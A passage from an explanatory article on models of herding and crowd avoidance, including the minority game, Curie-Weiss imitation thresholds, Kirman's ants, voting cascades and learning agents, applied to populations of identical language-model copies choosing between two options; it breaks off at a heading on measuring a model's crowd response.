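If every loser switches, the whole population soon moves from side to side together. If each loser switches with probability 0.002, only about one agent switches per round, and the split stays almost perfectly even. The distribution of M changes from one peak to two when the switching probability rises past a threshold proportional to 1/√N, so agents in larger populations must switch with a lower probability to keep the distribution at one peak.

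This solution requires each copy to remember which side it was on. It is also slow to correct an uneven split at the start. If all 1,001 copies begin on the same side and each loser switches with probability 0.002, they take about 350 rounds to reach an even split.

Fixing the choices of some agents can also reduce crowding. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2016) found in *Controlling herding in minority game systems* that there is always an optimal fraction to fix, whichever agents they fixed and however the agents were connected.

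More capable agents do not necessarily coordinate better. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language models competing for a shared resource do no better than humans or simple baselines.

### When imitation reduces crowding

Slanina tested whether imitation makes things worse when the payoffs punish crowding. He placed 1,001 agents in a line and made some of them potential imitators, who could see how much the neighbour on their left had won. If the neighbour was richer, the imitator copied its choice and gave it 5% of any gain. Otherwise, the imitator chose using its own tables.

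The agents had memories of 5, 6 or 7 rounds, so the game was in the crowded phase. As the share of potential imitators increased from zero, volatility first fell and then rose. At a memory of 7 rounds, volatility was much higher when all agents were potential imitators than when none were, but a moderate share still reduced volatility.

Slanina's follow-up, *Harms and benefits from social imitation*, explains why. Agents who copy one another act as a single player, so imitation leaves fewer separate players. If 1,001 agents with a memory of 7 rounds formed 300 groups of similar size, the ratio of histories to players would rise from 0.13 to 0.43, above the critical value.

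Grouping can also raise volatility, because each group moves several agents at once. If groups of g agents chose independently of one another, the volatility would be g, compared with 1 for individual agents choosing independently. Imitation therefore helps only if the population is already crowded enough and the groups stay small. When 80% of Slanina's agents were potential imitators, the lowest volatility across memory lengths was higher than without imitation.

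Challet and Zhang similarly found that adding identical players in the crowded phase at first lowered volatility, because it left fewer different players. A population made up entirely of identical copies is already a single group, so imitation cannot lower its volatility in this way.

Slanina's agents could learn from a neighbour, but they still competed with the whole population. In *The Local Minority Game*, by Moelbert and De Los Rios, agents compete only with those nearby. In the simplest version, the agents stand in a ring and each tries to choose differently from its two neighbours. If buyers and sellers alternate around the ring, everybody wins, whereas in the ordinary minority game more than half of the agents must lose every round.

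### Unequal resources

If one of two options can support more agents than the other, the best split is uneven, so a lopsided population can be well coordinated.

*Robustness of critical points in a complex adaptive system* (Liang and Huang, 2013) describes a game with two rooms, each containing a fixed amount of a resource. The agents in a room share its resource equally, and those in the room with more per agent win. If one room has 11 times as much as the other, the shares are equal when 11 of every 12 agents choose the richer room. M is then +0.83, yet no agent would gain by moving.

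In *Herd behavior in a complex adaptive system*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues studied this kind of game with human participants and in simulations. They found that a herd of typical size helps the population reach a balanced allocation when the ratio between the two resources is above a critical value, but does harm when the ratio is below it.

Liang and Huang's simulations show how this can happen. The simulations had 100 ordinary agents who did not know how much each room contained. Each agent had 11 strategy tables, each with a random lean anywhere from never choosing the richer room to always choosing it. When the richer room is much larger, the agents do best with the table that leans most strongly towards it. The strongest of 11 random leans averages about 92%, so about 92 of the 100 agents choose that room. That is almost exactly the right number at a ratio of 11, where fluctuations were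 smallest, but too few at higher ratios.

The researchers then added imitators, who each looked at several ordinary agents and joined the majority. Because most ordinary agents chose the richer room, almost all imitators did too, which raised that room's share of the whole population. The ratio with the smallest fluctuations rose from 11 to 13.5. When the researchers instead added contrarians, who joined the minority of the agents they looked at, that ratio fell to 6.5.

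## How strongly agents must react before one peak becomes two

The payoffs determine whether agents want to join the crowd or avoid it, but the shape of the distribution also depends on how strongly they react. Suppose agents imitate, and 52% of them bought in the last round. If each agent now buys with probability 0.51, the buyers' majority will shrink from round to round, but if that probability is 0.53, it will grow.

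### The threshold for imitation

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, made this idea precise for people who choose between two options. The value of an option to a person has three parts: a private benefit, a benefit from matching what others choose on average, and a random part that differs between people. Under a standard assumption about the random part, each person chooses +1 with probability

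P(+1) = ½[1 + tanh(βM + h)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. The built-in lean, h, is an agent's preference when the crowd is evenly split, and the crowd response, β, measures how steeply the agent's choice changes with M.

An agent's average choice is then tanh(βM + h). In a large population the random parts average out, so M can stay constant only if it equals the average choice it produces:

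M = tanh(βM + h)

Physicists call this the Curie-Weiss equation. They use it for a simple model of a magnet, in which every atom points up or down and tends to align with the average direction of the others.

If the agents have no lean, h is zero and an even split always solves the equation. Whether the split survives a small disturbance depends on β. Near M = 0, tanh(βM) is almost equal to βM, so each round multiplies a small imbalance by about β. With β = 0.8, an imbalance of 0.05 shrinks to 0.04, then 0.03, and continues toward zero. With β = 1.5, the same imbalance grows to 0.07, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.24, and eventually levels off near 0.86 because the curve flattens as agents approach unanimity. An initial imbalance of −0.05 leads to −0.86 in the same way.

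The even split therefore loses its stability at β = 1, and two peaks move apart from zero as β increases further.

| Crowd response β | Peaks in M | Share of agents on the larger side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 75% |
| 1.2 | ±0.66 | 83% |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 98% |

The peaks separate quickly. An increase in β from 1 to 1.1 is enough to turn an even split into a 75–25 split.

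The result does not depend on the exact shape of tanh. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* shows that other assumptions about the random part can also produce several stable outcomes. For any smooth response that treats the two options alike, the even split becomes unstable when the slope at M = 0 exceeds 1.

The crowd response β depends on how much agents care about the crowd and how little chance affects their choices. Bouchaud writes these as separate quantities, but only their product matters for the threshold. For a language model that answers immediately, temperature is one source of chance. Suppose the score of "buy" exceeds that of "sell" by 3M. The formula for token probabilities gives β = 3/(2T), which is 1.5 at a temperature of 1 and 0.75 at a temperature of 2, so doubling the temperature here would merge the two peaks.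 But De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that temperature had little effect on how their agents followed the group, so researchers need to measure β for each model and prompt.

Imitation also widens the distribution of M below the threshold. If agents update one at a time, the volatility is about 1/(1 − β), so at β = 0.8 it is 5. For 1,000 agents, the standard deviation of M is then 0.07, compared with 0.03 for coin flips. The distribution still has one peak, which narrows as the population grows.

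Above the threshold, a large population stays on whichever side it reaches first. Bouchaud shows that the time it needs to cross to the other side grows exponentially with the number of agents.

If each agent reconsiders once per round on average, then at β = 1.5, 50 agents need several thousand rounds to cross from one peak to the other, and 100 agents need about two million. A record of one large population will therefore show a single peak, at +0.86 or −0.86. The second peak appears only when an experimenter restarts the population many times.

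### When the copies share a lean

So far neither option has had an advantage. But copies of one model often lean toward the same option, and this shared lean can remove one of the peaks. The table shows the effect at β = 1.5.

| Lean h | Chance of choosing the favoured option when the crowd is split | Peaks in M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.86 and +0.86 |
| 0.1 | 55% | −0.80 and +0.89 |
| 0.2 | 60% | −0.65 and +0.92 |
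| 0.3 | 65% | +0.94 only |

To find where the second peak disappears, plot tanh(βM + h) against M and look for the points where the curve crosses the diagonal line. Without a lean there are three crossings: the two peaks and the unstable even split between them. A positive lean shifts the curve so that the negative peak and the unstable point move towards each other. They merge when the curve only touches the diagonal, which requires a slope of exactly 1:

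β(1 − M²) = 1

For β = 1.5, this gives M = −0.58, and substituting it into the Curie-Weiss equation gives h = 0.21. With any stronger lean, only the favoured side can hold a lasting majority. An agent with a lean of 0.21 chooses the favoured option about 60% of the time when the crowd is evenly split.

The copies still herd in this case, but always on the same side. If 1,000 isolated copies each chose an option with probability 0.6, about 600 would pick it. If they also imitated one another with β = 1.5, about 960 would. An observer who looked only for two peaks would miss this herding.

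With a weaker lean, the outcome depends on the starting split. At h = 0.1, the unstable point is at M = −0.21, so a large population stays on the unfavoured side only if more than about 60% of agents begin there. The outcome depended on the starting split in a similar way for the Gemma 3 agents that De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested.

A slight lean toward one option can make the second peak hard to observe without removing it. Suppose each copy chooses one option 52.5% of the time when the crowd is split, and the population starts from an even split. At β = 1.5, with copies updating one at a time, about 70% of runs with 50 copies would end on the favoured side. With 1,000 copies, about 99% would, because chance has less influence on a larger population. An experimenter would need roughly 1,600 separate calls to distinguish 52.5% from 50%.

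Differences in lean between agents have the opposite effect. Bouchaud notes that sudden collective jumps happen more easily in homogeneous populations than in diverse ones. For example, suppose an operator writes two prompts. When the crowd is evenly split, copies with one prompt buy 88% of the time and copies with the other sell 88% of the time. If half the copies get each prompt and β is 1.5 for all of them, the slope of the population's average response at M = 0 falls from 1.5 to 0.63, and the only stable outcome is an even split. The slope falls because each copy already has a firm preference, so a small change in the crowd affects it less.

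### How avoiding the crowd can give two peaks

If agents avoid the crowd, the crowd response changes sign, and an agent's average choice becomes −tanh(βM). Whether the group then splits evenly depends on when agents act.

When all agents react simultaneously to the last outcome, the new value of M is −tanh(βM). At β = 1.5, an imbalance of +0.05 becomes −0.07, then +0.11, −0.17 and +0.24. The imbalance grows exactly as it does under imitation, but its sign changes every round. Eventually it swings between +0.86 and −0.86, so 93% of agents choose one side in one round and 93% choose the other side in the next. Below β = 1, the swings die out.

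If agents act one at a time, each sees the effect of earlier moves before choosing. Any surplus on one side makes the next agent more likely to choose the other, so M settles near zero however large β is. The two sides stay more balanced than if agents chose by coin flip, with a volatility of about 1/(1 + β), or 0.4 at β = 1.5.

Most real populations fall between these extremes. Bouchaud's version of the model includes a probability μ that an agent reconsiders its choice in a given round. Applied to crowd avoidance, it gives lasting swings only if

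μ(1 + β) > 2

At β = 1.5, the swings occur only if more than 80% of agents reconsider in the same round, but at β = 9, 20% is enough. An operator could therefore prevent the swings by making copies act at different times, provided each copy sees up-to-date information.

Agents that avoid each other's choices change sides every round, while agents that imitate each other stay on one side until we restart the population. A histogram of M over many rounds has the same two peaks in both cases if we restart the imitators many times, so we need the order of the rounds to tell them apart.

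Mathematicians have proved similar results for drivers choosing between two roads, where each road's travel time rises in proportion to its traffic. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, covered the case where drivers respond only to the last round's travel times. With two equal roads, their equation reduces to −tanh(βM), where β = a/4 and a is a parameter they call the intensity of choice. They proved that above the threshold, almost every starting point leads to the same swing between two values.

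The intensity of choice, β, is proportional to the total amount of traffic, because travel times depend on the number of cars on each road rather than the share of drivers who choose it. β would likewise grow with the number of trading agents if they responded to the number of surplus buyers rather than the percentage, so a population of 50 might settle down while one of 1,000 keeps swinging widely.

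Agents that remember more than the last round can still overshoot. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied drivers who use multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that lowers the probability of choosing an option each time it performs badly. They attribute the instability to collective overcorrection, in which drivers on the crowded road all have a strong reason to leave, and so many do that the other road becomes congested.

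With equal roads, these drivers settle at an even split if a is at most 8. For drivers who remember only the last round, the threshold is 4. Above 8, the split alternates between two values. In a large enough population, nearly everyone uses the same road at the same time, and the average travel time approaches twice the minimum.

If the roads differ, strong enough reactions lead to chaos, in which the split of traffic changes irregularly even though the model contains no randomness. Suppose travel times are equal when 70% of drivers take one road. Once a exceeds 9.5, that split becomes unstable and the traffic repeats every two rounds. As a increases further, the traffic repeats every four rounds and eventually stops repeating. The long-run average is still exactly 70%, so an operator who monitored only that average would miss the instability.

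Forgetting makes the swings start earlier but can also make them more regular. In an example from Bielawski and colleagues, 40% of drivers should take one road. Drivers with perfect memory produce chaos if they react strongly enough. If past costs lose half their weight every round, the worst outcome is a regular swing between two values.

### Two peaks that vanish in large populations

Imitation can also produce two peaks without crossing the threshold at β = 1. The best-known example is the economist Alan Kirman's model of ants in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993). Kirman wanted to explain why ants with two identical food sources concentrate on one and later switch to the other. Researchers had seen the same pattern in people choosing between restaurants.

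In the model, one randomly chosen ant at a time may change its food source in either of two ways. It switches spontaneously with a small probability ε, or it meets another random ant and adopts that ant's source with probability r. The distribution has two peaks if

ε(N − 1) < r

where N is the number of ants. If the two sides are equal, every split is equally likely, and if ε(N − 1) is larger than r, there is one peak at an even split. The number of ants appears in the condition, so the same ants behave differently in colonies of different sizes. The table shows the case with ε = 0.005 and r = 0.5.

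| Number of ants | Distribution of M | Standard deviation of M |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Two peaks | 0.92 |
| 50 | Two peaks | 0.72 |
| 101 | Flat | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | One peak | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | One peak | 0.02 |

An experiment with 50 such agents would show strong herding on alternating sides, but most of it would disappear with 100,000.

Recruitment in this model has no preferred direction. If 60% of ants are at one source, each ant there is less likely to meet an ant from the other source, but more ants there can be recruited away. These effects cancel exactly, so recruitment moves M at random. The random movements average out in a large colony, as *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* (2013) also explains, but spontaneous switching always pulls M towards zero.

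A 0.5% chance of switching spontaneously has the same effect as a 1% chance of choosing a source by coin flip. When an ant reconsiders, it is 50 times as likely to copy another ant as to flip a coin, so the slope of its response to the crowd is 50/51, or 0.98. The slope approaches 1 as spontaneous switching becomes rarer, but never exceeds it. Kirman's ants are therefore always just below the threshold, where a small population can fluctuate widely.

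Later versions of the model remove the dependence on population size. According to *Signal amplification in an agent-based herding model* (2013), some researchers made an agent's chance of being recruited proportional to the number of agents on the other side instead of their share. In *Schrödinger's ants*, Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020) analysed a rescaled version in which the distribution's shape depends only on the ratio of spontaneous switching to recruitment, with two peaks when the ratio is below 1. This version may suit platforms where each agent meets more others as the population grows.

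Moran and colleagues also calculated that the colony typically takes 1/(2ε) rounds to change sides, whatever the strength of recruitment, where a round gives every ant one chance to reconsider on average. With ε = 0.005, that is about 100 rounds. In the Brock-Durlauf model, adding agents makes such changes exponentially rarer. A large population that often changes sides therefore behaves more like the ants than like imitators with a crowd response well above 1.

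### A voting experiment with people

The ants stay below the threshold because each copies one other ant at a time. An agent that looks at several others and joins their majority responds more steeply. If 60% of a large population buys, most of a random group of three will be buyers about 65% of the time. Near an even split, the slope of this response is 1.5.

Hisakado and Mori (2011), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, analysed both kinds of copying in a sequence of voters. Some voters are independent and choose the correct option with probability q, while the rest are "herders" who rely on earlier votes. If herders copy in proportion to the votes for each option, the correct option always wins in the long run, provided that independent voters favour it. If herders always join the majority, a wrong majority can sustain itself once their share exceeds

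1 − 1/(2q)

When the wrong option is ahead, every herder votes for it, so the only correct votes come from independent voters who choose correctly. If these make up less than half of all votes, the wrong option stays ahead. The critical share of herders, above which this happens, is 50% when independent voters are always right and 17% when they are right 60% of the time. In Hisakado and Mori's approximate analysis, there is no transition from one peak to two if herders see fewer than three earlier votes.

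In *Phase transition to a two-peak phase in an information-cascade voting experiment*, Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2012) studied how people copy by giving students two-choice quiz questions, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster. At Kitasato University, 62 students in two groups of 31 answered 100 questions. At Hokkaido University, 104 students in two groups of 52 answered up to 120 questions each.

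The students in a group answered each question one after another. Each answered first from their own knowledge, then again after seeing how some of the earlier students had voted. In the final version, they saw the totals for everyone before them. They earned more for correct answers, but nothing for agreeing with the others.

The two Hokkaido groups produced 240 sequences of answers. When students answered alone, between 35% and 65% were correct in 125 sequences. When they saw all earlier answers, only 27 sequences ended in that range, and the distribution of the percentage correct changed from one peak to two, with at least 85% of students correct in 104 sequences and 5% to 35% correct in 60.

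Imitation explains only part of the lower peak. The wrong answer won a majority in 76 sequences, but in 49 of these, fewer than 45% of students had answered correctly on their own. On those questions, students already leaned towards the wrong answer, and seeing one another's votes often strengthened that lean.

To isolate the effect of copying, Mori and colleagues excluded these questions and estimated how many students did not know each answer, assuming that those students guessed correctly half the time. If 60% of a group answered correctly on their own, about 80% did not know the answer. In the Hokkaido results, wrong majorities became more common as this share rose.

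| Average share who did not know the answer | Sequences with a wrong majority | Rate at which differences between sequences shrank (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0 of 33 | 1.43 |
| 63% | 2 of 45 | 0.90 |
| 79% | 9 of 46 | 0.28 |
| 97% | 16 of 43 | 0.09 |

The last column shows how quickly the sequences converged as more students voted. The variance in the proportion of correct answers fell roughly as t^(−γ), where t is the number of votes. For independent votes, γ is 1. A γ of zero would mean that some sequences stayed correct and others stayed wrong however many students voted. At 97% the estimate is close to zero, but about 50 students are too few to show whether the sequences would eventually have converged.

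Mori and colleagues therefore estimated the copying rule and used it to simulate longer sequences. For students who did not know the answer and saw all earlier votes, the average choice was approximately

0.761 × tanh(1.90M)

where M now describes the earlier votes. The slope at an even split is 0.761 × 1.90, or about 1.45, which is above the threshold. It was lower when students saw fewer votes. The estimates give a slope of 0.14 with one visible vote, 0.40 with five, 0.69 with 11 and 1.18 with 21. People responded more strongly to the same percentage when it came from a larger group, so limiting how many earlier choices they could see would have kept them below the threshold.

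In the simulations of up to a million voters, two peaks survived only if more than 93.4% of voters did not know the answer. This share is so high because voters who know the answer always choose the same side, which gives the population a lean. The calculation that showed the second peak disappearing at h = 0.21 also gives 93.4% when applied to the students' copying rule. In a very large population, a wrong majority cannot last once about 7% of voters know the answer.

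Fifty voters can still end with a wrong majority well below that threshold. At 79%, this happened in about a fifth of the sequences with real groups, and in a similar share of simulations of the same length. In longer simulations, wrong majorities became rarer and eventually disappeared. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a transition relies heavily on the simulations, and that all their subjects were university students.

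Another experiment suggests that people can be close to the threshold when they choose among many options. *Of Songs and Men* fitted a model of imitation to data from an online music market that Salganik and colleagues created. The model has a transition between weak imitation and a "fashion" phase, in which peer pressure strongly distorts the ranking of individual preferences. In one version of the experiment, the estimated strength of social influence was close to the value at which this transition occurs.

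## What learning from past outcomes adds

An agent with a fixed crowd response reacts to a 60% majority the same way in round 1,000 as in round 1, even if following the majority has kept going badly. Sinha and Raghavendra built a model in which agents adjust their reactions over time. Their model can produce one peak or two, depending mainly on how quickly agents turn against a choice they keep repeating and how strongly they correct themselves after disagreeing with the majority.

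### Two rules for each agent

Besides its current choice S, which is +1 or −1, each agent has a personal belief θ. The first rule determines the next choice:

S(t+1) = +1 if A(t) > θ(t), and −1 otherwise

Here A(t) is the average choice in round t of the agent's neighbours, the agents it can observe. If three of four neighbours bought, A is +0.5, so an agent with θ = 0.3 buys and one with θ = 0.6 sells. An agent with a higher θ must see more of its neighbours buy before it buys.

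The second rule updates the belief:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + μS(t+1) + λS(t)D(t)

D(t) is 1 if the agent's choice in round t went against the majority of the whole population, and 0 if it did not.

The term with μ, the adaptation rate, makes an agent less likely to repeat its last choice. Buying raises θ by μ, so the agent needs a slightly larger majority of buyers before it buys again, and selling lowers θ by the same amount. Sinha and Raghavendra use this term in place of a budget, since nobody can keep buying or selling forever.

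The term with λ, the learning rate, applies only after an agent disagrees with the majority. If an agent bought while most others sold, its θ rises by λ, and the agent becomes more likely to sell. Sinha and Pan (2007) explain in *How a "Hit" is Born* that the agents know nothing about the quality of the two options, so they treat the majority's choice as the better one. In practice, people might learn the majority's choice from a market index, a survey or the news.

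### From one peak to two

In the main simulations, 10,000 agents occupy a 100 by 100 grid and see only their nearest neighbours. The adaptation rate is 0.1, and each simulation lasts 50,000 rounds. When λ = 0, the distribution of M has one peak at zero, and neighbours tend to make opposite choices, in a chessboard pattern. When λ is positive, large clusters of agents make the same choice and the distribution has two peaks.

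The majority still changes sides sometimes, but the average time it spends on each side grows with both λ and the number of agents. If λ is much larger than μ, one side keeps the majority for the whole simulation, and the starting conditions determine which side. Sinha and Pan found that the typical size of the majority hardly depended on the size of the grid.

In *Market Polarization in Presence of Individual Choice Volatility*, Sinha and Raghavendra also studied well-mixed populations, where each agent sees either everybody or a few others chosen at random every round. If everybody sees everybody and μ is below 1, two peaks appear without any learning. The whole population alternates between buying and selling with a period of about 4/μ rounds. At μ = 1 the peaks merge into one at zero, but a λ of 1 or more separates them again.

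The critical value of μ is 3/4 if each agent sees four random others and zero if it sees two. At μ = 0.1, agents with four random neighbours therefore herd without learning, but agents with four fixed neighbours on a grid stay balanced. Trading agents that all watch one price are probably closer to the case with random neighbours.

The critical value of 1 follows from a short calculation. In a balanced, well-mixed population, agents with a negative θ buy and the rest sell. Buying then raises an agent's θ by μ and selling lowers it by μ, so every agent alternates between the two. If the agents' starting beliefs vary enough, their values of θ end up spread evenly between −μ and +μ.

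Now suppose a small surplus of buyers, M, appears. The cut-off moves from 0 to M, so a fraction M/(2μ) of the agents buy instead of selling, which raises the average choice by M/μ. Earlier surpluses have also shifted the beliefs, by an amount equal to the previous round's M. Together, these effects give

M(t+1) = [M(t) − M(t−1)]/μ

Disturbances grow if μ is below 1 and die out if it is above 1. At μ = 0.5, a surplus of 0.01 that follows an even split becomes 0.02, 0.02, 0, −0.04 and −0.08 in the next five rounds. The immediate response, 1/μ, plays much the same role as the crowd response β, and it also must exceed 1 for the even split to become unstable.

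### How a majority can last while its members change

Individual agents keep switching sides even when the majority stays the same. Sinha and Raghavendra show this in a line of 100 agents. One side becomes dominant as λ increases, but every agent still regularly changes its choice. They compare this to elections in which many voters change their minds but the same party stays in power.

The second rule determines how often an agent has to switch. Suppose buyers hold a lasting majority. Each purchase raises an agent's θ by μ. Each sale lowers it by μ, and then by a further λ because the agent went against the majority. An agent with a θ above 1 always sells and one with a θ below −1 always buys, so θ cannot drift away, and the rises and falls must cancel in the long run. If s is the share of rounds in which the agent sells, then

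μ(1 − s) = (μ + λ)s

This gives s = μ/(2μ + λ). The average of M while the majority lasts is 1 − 2s, or λ/(2μ + λ).

| Learning rate λ, with μ = 0.1 | Share of rounds in which each agent opposes the majority | Average size of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.83 |

With λ = 0, the formula gives M = 0, so any majority is temporary. A well-mixed population without learning therefore alternates between the two sides. Its histogram of M has two peaks, as it does with learning, but each majority lasts only about 2/μ rounds.

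The share of language-model agents choosing an option can also stay constant while every agent alternates, as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) note in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They tested four small open-weight models in repeated two-player games. When the players could not exchange messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its choice from one round to the next 94% of the time, and Granite 3.3 8B did so 92% of the time.

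The alternation was not a sensible response to the payoffs, because it appeared even in a game where one choice was better whatever the other player did. To test whether agents behave as the model predicts, an experimenter therefore has to record each agent's choices as well as M.

### When every copy starts with the same belief

Sinha and Raghavendra's agents start with random beliefs, but copies of one AI model may start with identical ones. Suppose 1,000 copies all have θ = 0 and see everyone's choices, with μ = 0.5 and λ = 0. All have just bought, so A is +1. Under the first rule, an agent sells when A equals θ.

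| Round | A | θ before choosing | Everyone's choice | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | Buy | 0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.5 | Buy | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | Sell | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | Sell | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | Sell | −0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.5 | Sell | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | Sell | −1.5 |
| 8 | −1 | −1.5 | Buy | −1 |
| 9 | +1 | −1 | Buy | −0.5 |
| 10 | +1 | −0.5 | Buy | 0 |
| 11 | +1 | 0 | Buy | 0.5 |
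| 12 | +1 | 0.5 | Buy | 1 |
| 13 | +1 | 1 | Sell | 0.5 |

From round 3 onwards, the copies sell for five rounds, buy for five, and repeat. This 10-round cycle is longer than the approximate period of 4/μ = 8 because θ moves in steps and has to pass −1 before the copies buy again. At μ = 0.1, each run of buying or selling would last 21 rounds.

Identical copies always make the same choice, so M is always +1 or −1, even when μ is above 1. At μ = 2, for example, they buy twice, sell twice and repeat, while a population with varied beliefs would settle near an even split. The transition at μ = 1 therefore exists only in populations whose beliefs differ.

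The learning term has no effect on identical copies either, because it applies only to agents that disagree with the majority, and no copy ever does. Increasing λ makes a majority last longer when agents have different beliefs, but these copies would still change sides every five rounds at any λ.

Randomness could separate the copies, since a copy that chooses differently by chance also updates its belief differently. The main version of the model has no randomness, but Sinha and Raghavendra also tried a version in which agents follow the first rule only with some probability. M has one peak when agents ignore their information and choose at random, but two when they follow it closely in a well-mixed population, even without learning. Language models also choose partly at random, so the noisy version fits them better.

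The learning rule may describe a platform that promotes whatever most agents recommend, but not a market where agents profit by being in the minority. To model such a market, we could reverse the rule and move θ against any choice that agreed with the majority. For the copies in the table, a correction of 0.5 would shorten the runs from five rounds to four. Every copy would still lose every round, because all of them would make the same correction at the same time.

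### Reinforcement learners in the minority game

Learning can greatly reduce crowding if each agent learns from its own payoffs. In *Optimal coordination of resources*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023) simulated a minority game in which 101 agents chose between going to a bar and staying at home. The agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action.

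Each agent has a private table with one row for every possible attendance in the last round and one column for each action. All values start at zero. After every round, the agent updates the value of the action it took, keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of a new estimate. The new estimate is the point it won, if any, plus 0.9 times the value it expects in the next round.

To choose an action, the agent converts the two values into probabilities using the formula that language models apply to token scores, with a setting τ in place of temperature.

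| Setting τ | Result |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Attendance often repeats in a cycle; average volatility is near 1 |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | Attendance is always 50 or 51; volatility is 0.01 |
| 0.5 | Volatility is above 1 |
| 5 or more | Volatility is near 1, as with coin flips |

Zheng and colleagues represent the two choices as 0 and 1, which makes their volatility figures a quarter of those shown here.

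In the best range, 50 agents always go to the bar and 50 always stay home. The last agent switches at random and always loses, because whichever side it joins becomes the majority. The other 100 each win about half the time. In every round, 50 agents win, which is the most the game allows. If everyone flipped a coin, an average of about 46.5 would win.

This result gives some hope that copies of one model can coordinate, because the agents start with the same rule and the same empty table. Their first choices are random, so some win and others lose, and they record different experiences. Those differences grow into lasting preferences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the differences between the agents' policies make such good coordination possible. They found similar results with up to 1,001 agents.

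Some randomness helps the agents leave poor cycles, but too much prevents stable preferences from forming. At τ = 0.5, some agents keep a strong preference for a long time while others switch often. The agents that rarely switch can push attendance to one side for many rounds, which makes the fluctuations larger than if every agent chose by coin flip. Agents that forget quickly and give little weight to future rewards also coordinate badly.

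Other learning methods reach balance in a different way or not at all. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers early studies in which Q-learning reduced herding but left large, persistent fluctuations. The review attributes these fluctuations to agents considering only their own actions. It also describes a method that adjusts choice probabilities directly. Each agent using this method still chooses almost at random, but the agents' choices offset one another slightly, enough to keep volatility low.

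### Learning from a record in the prompt

A deployed language model does not normally update its weights after each choice. It can still learn from past rounds if the operator includes a record of them in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. That record would have to take the place of the private Q-table.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested whether private records are enough. In ten runs of 60 rounds each, 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. In one condition, each agent saw only its own choices and travel times from the last five days. The prompts also gave agents slightly different attitudes to lost time and told them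 to consider how others might react.

On average, 99% of the agents changed roads every day, with about 98% on one road and 2% on the other, so they did not settle into separate roles. The average journey took 96 minutes, compared with 60.8 minutes if the agents had chosen by coin flip.

In one run, the agents began with a random split of 21 to 29, which became 29 to 21 in the next round. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the 21 on the faster road stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. From then on, almost all the agents had nearly the same recent experience, so their records, though private, no longer gave them much reason to choose differently.

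Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learners that keep their own estimates of travel times and usually choose the road with the lower one. Information about both roads had opposite effects on the two populations.

| Information agents receive | Average share on the busier road, GPT-5.4 mini | Average share on the busier road, simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Own past journeys only | 98% | 56% |
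| Own journeys and yesterday's times for both roads | 73% | 94% |

With only their own experience to learn from, the learners split between the roads about as evenly as 50 coin flips would. Giving everyone the same travel times made their estimates more alike, and they crowded onto the same road. The same information reduced crowding among the GPT agents, but they still crowded much more than if they had chosen by coin flip.

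The format of the record matters too. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. When each prompt contained the full conversation so far, an average of only about 15% of agents took the less crowded route. With a summary of past rounds instead, about 40% did, close to the 41% that coin flips would give.

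The split also became more even over time when agents were given summaries, but improved little or not at all when they were given full conversations. Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that those with full conversations often considered only the previous round. Agents also switched less when they saw only their own past actions. GPT-4o is an older model, but an operator could run the same comparison on a current one without changing its weights.

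### Retraining every copy at once

Developers can also retrain the model on outcomes from deployment. But changing the weights changes every copy, so an agent that keeps losing cannot develop a different policy from one that keeps winning. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a basic constraint on agents that share one learned policy.

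Suppose 1,001 copies each buy with probability 0.6 in a minority game. About 601 buy, so the sellers win, and retraining makes selling more likely. If the update lowers the probability to 0.4, the buyers win next time, and the following update may reverse the change. Smaller updates could bring the probability close to 0.5, but the copies would then do only as well as if each had flipped a coin.

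Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, studied the smallest version of this problem. Two agents with the same policy choose between two actions and succeed only if their choices differ. They always fail if the policy is deterministic, because they choose alike, but succeed half the time if each chooses at random. The standard methods that Patil and colleagues tested reached a success rate of about 0.5.

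The paper's own method succeeded every time. Each agent draws a random number and shares it with the others, and the ranking of the numbers gives the agents different roles even though they all use the same weights. The method also worked with three agents and three actions when the agents had trained in that setup, but not when they had trained only in pairs.

Retraining could also teach every copy the rule that Reents and colleagues studied, in which only losers switch sides, each with a small probability. Each copy would then need its last choice and result in its prompt, as well as a reliable source of random numbers.

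## Measuring how one model reacts to the crowd

Copies of a model share the same weights, so an experimenter can measure their crowd response β and built-in lean h by testing one copy before creating a population. The experimenter shows that copy many invented crowds and counts its answers. If the models of collective choice apply, the experimenter can then use β and h to predict whether the distribution of M will have one peak or two.

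### The procedure

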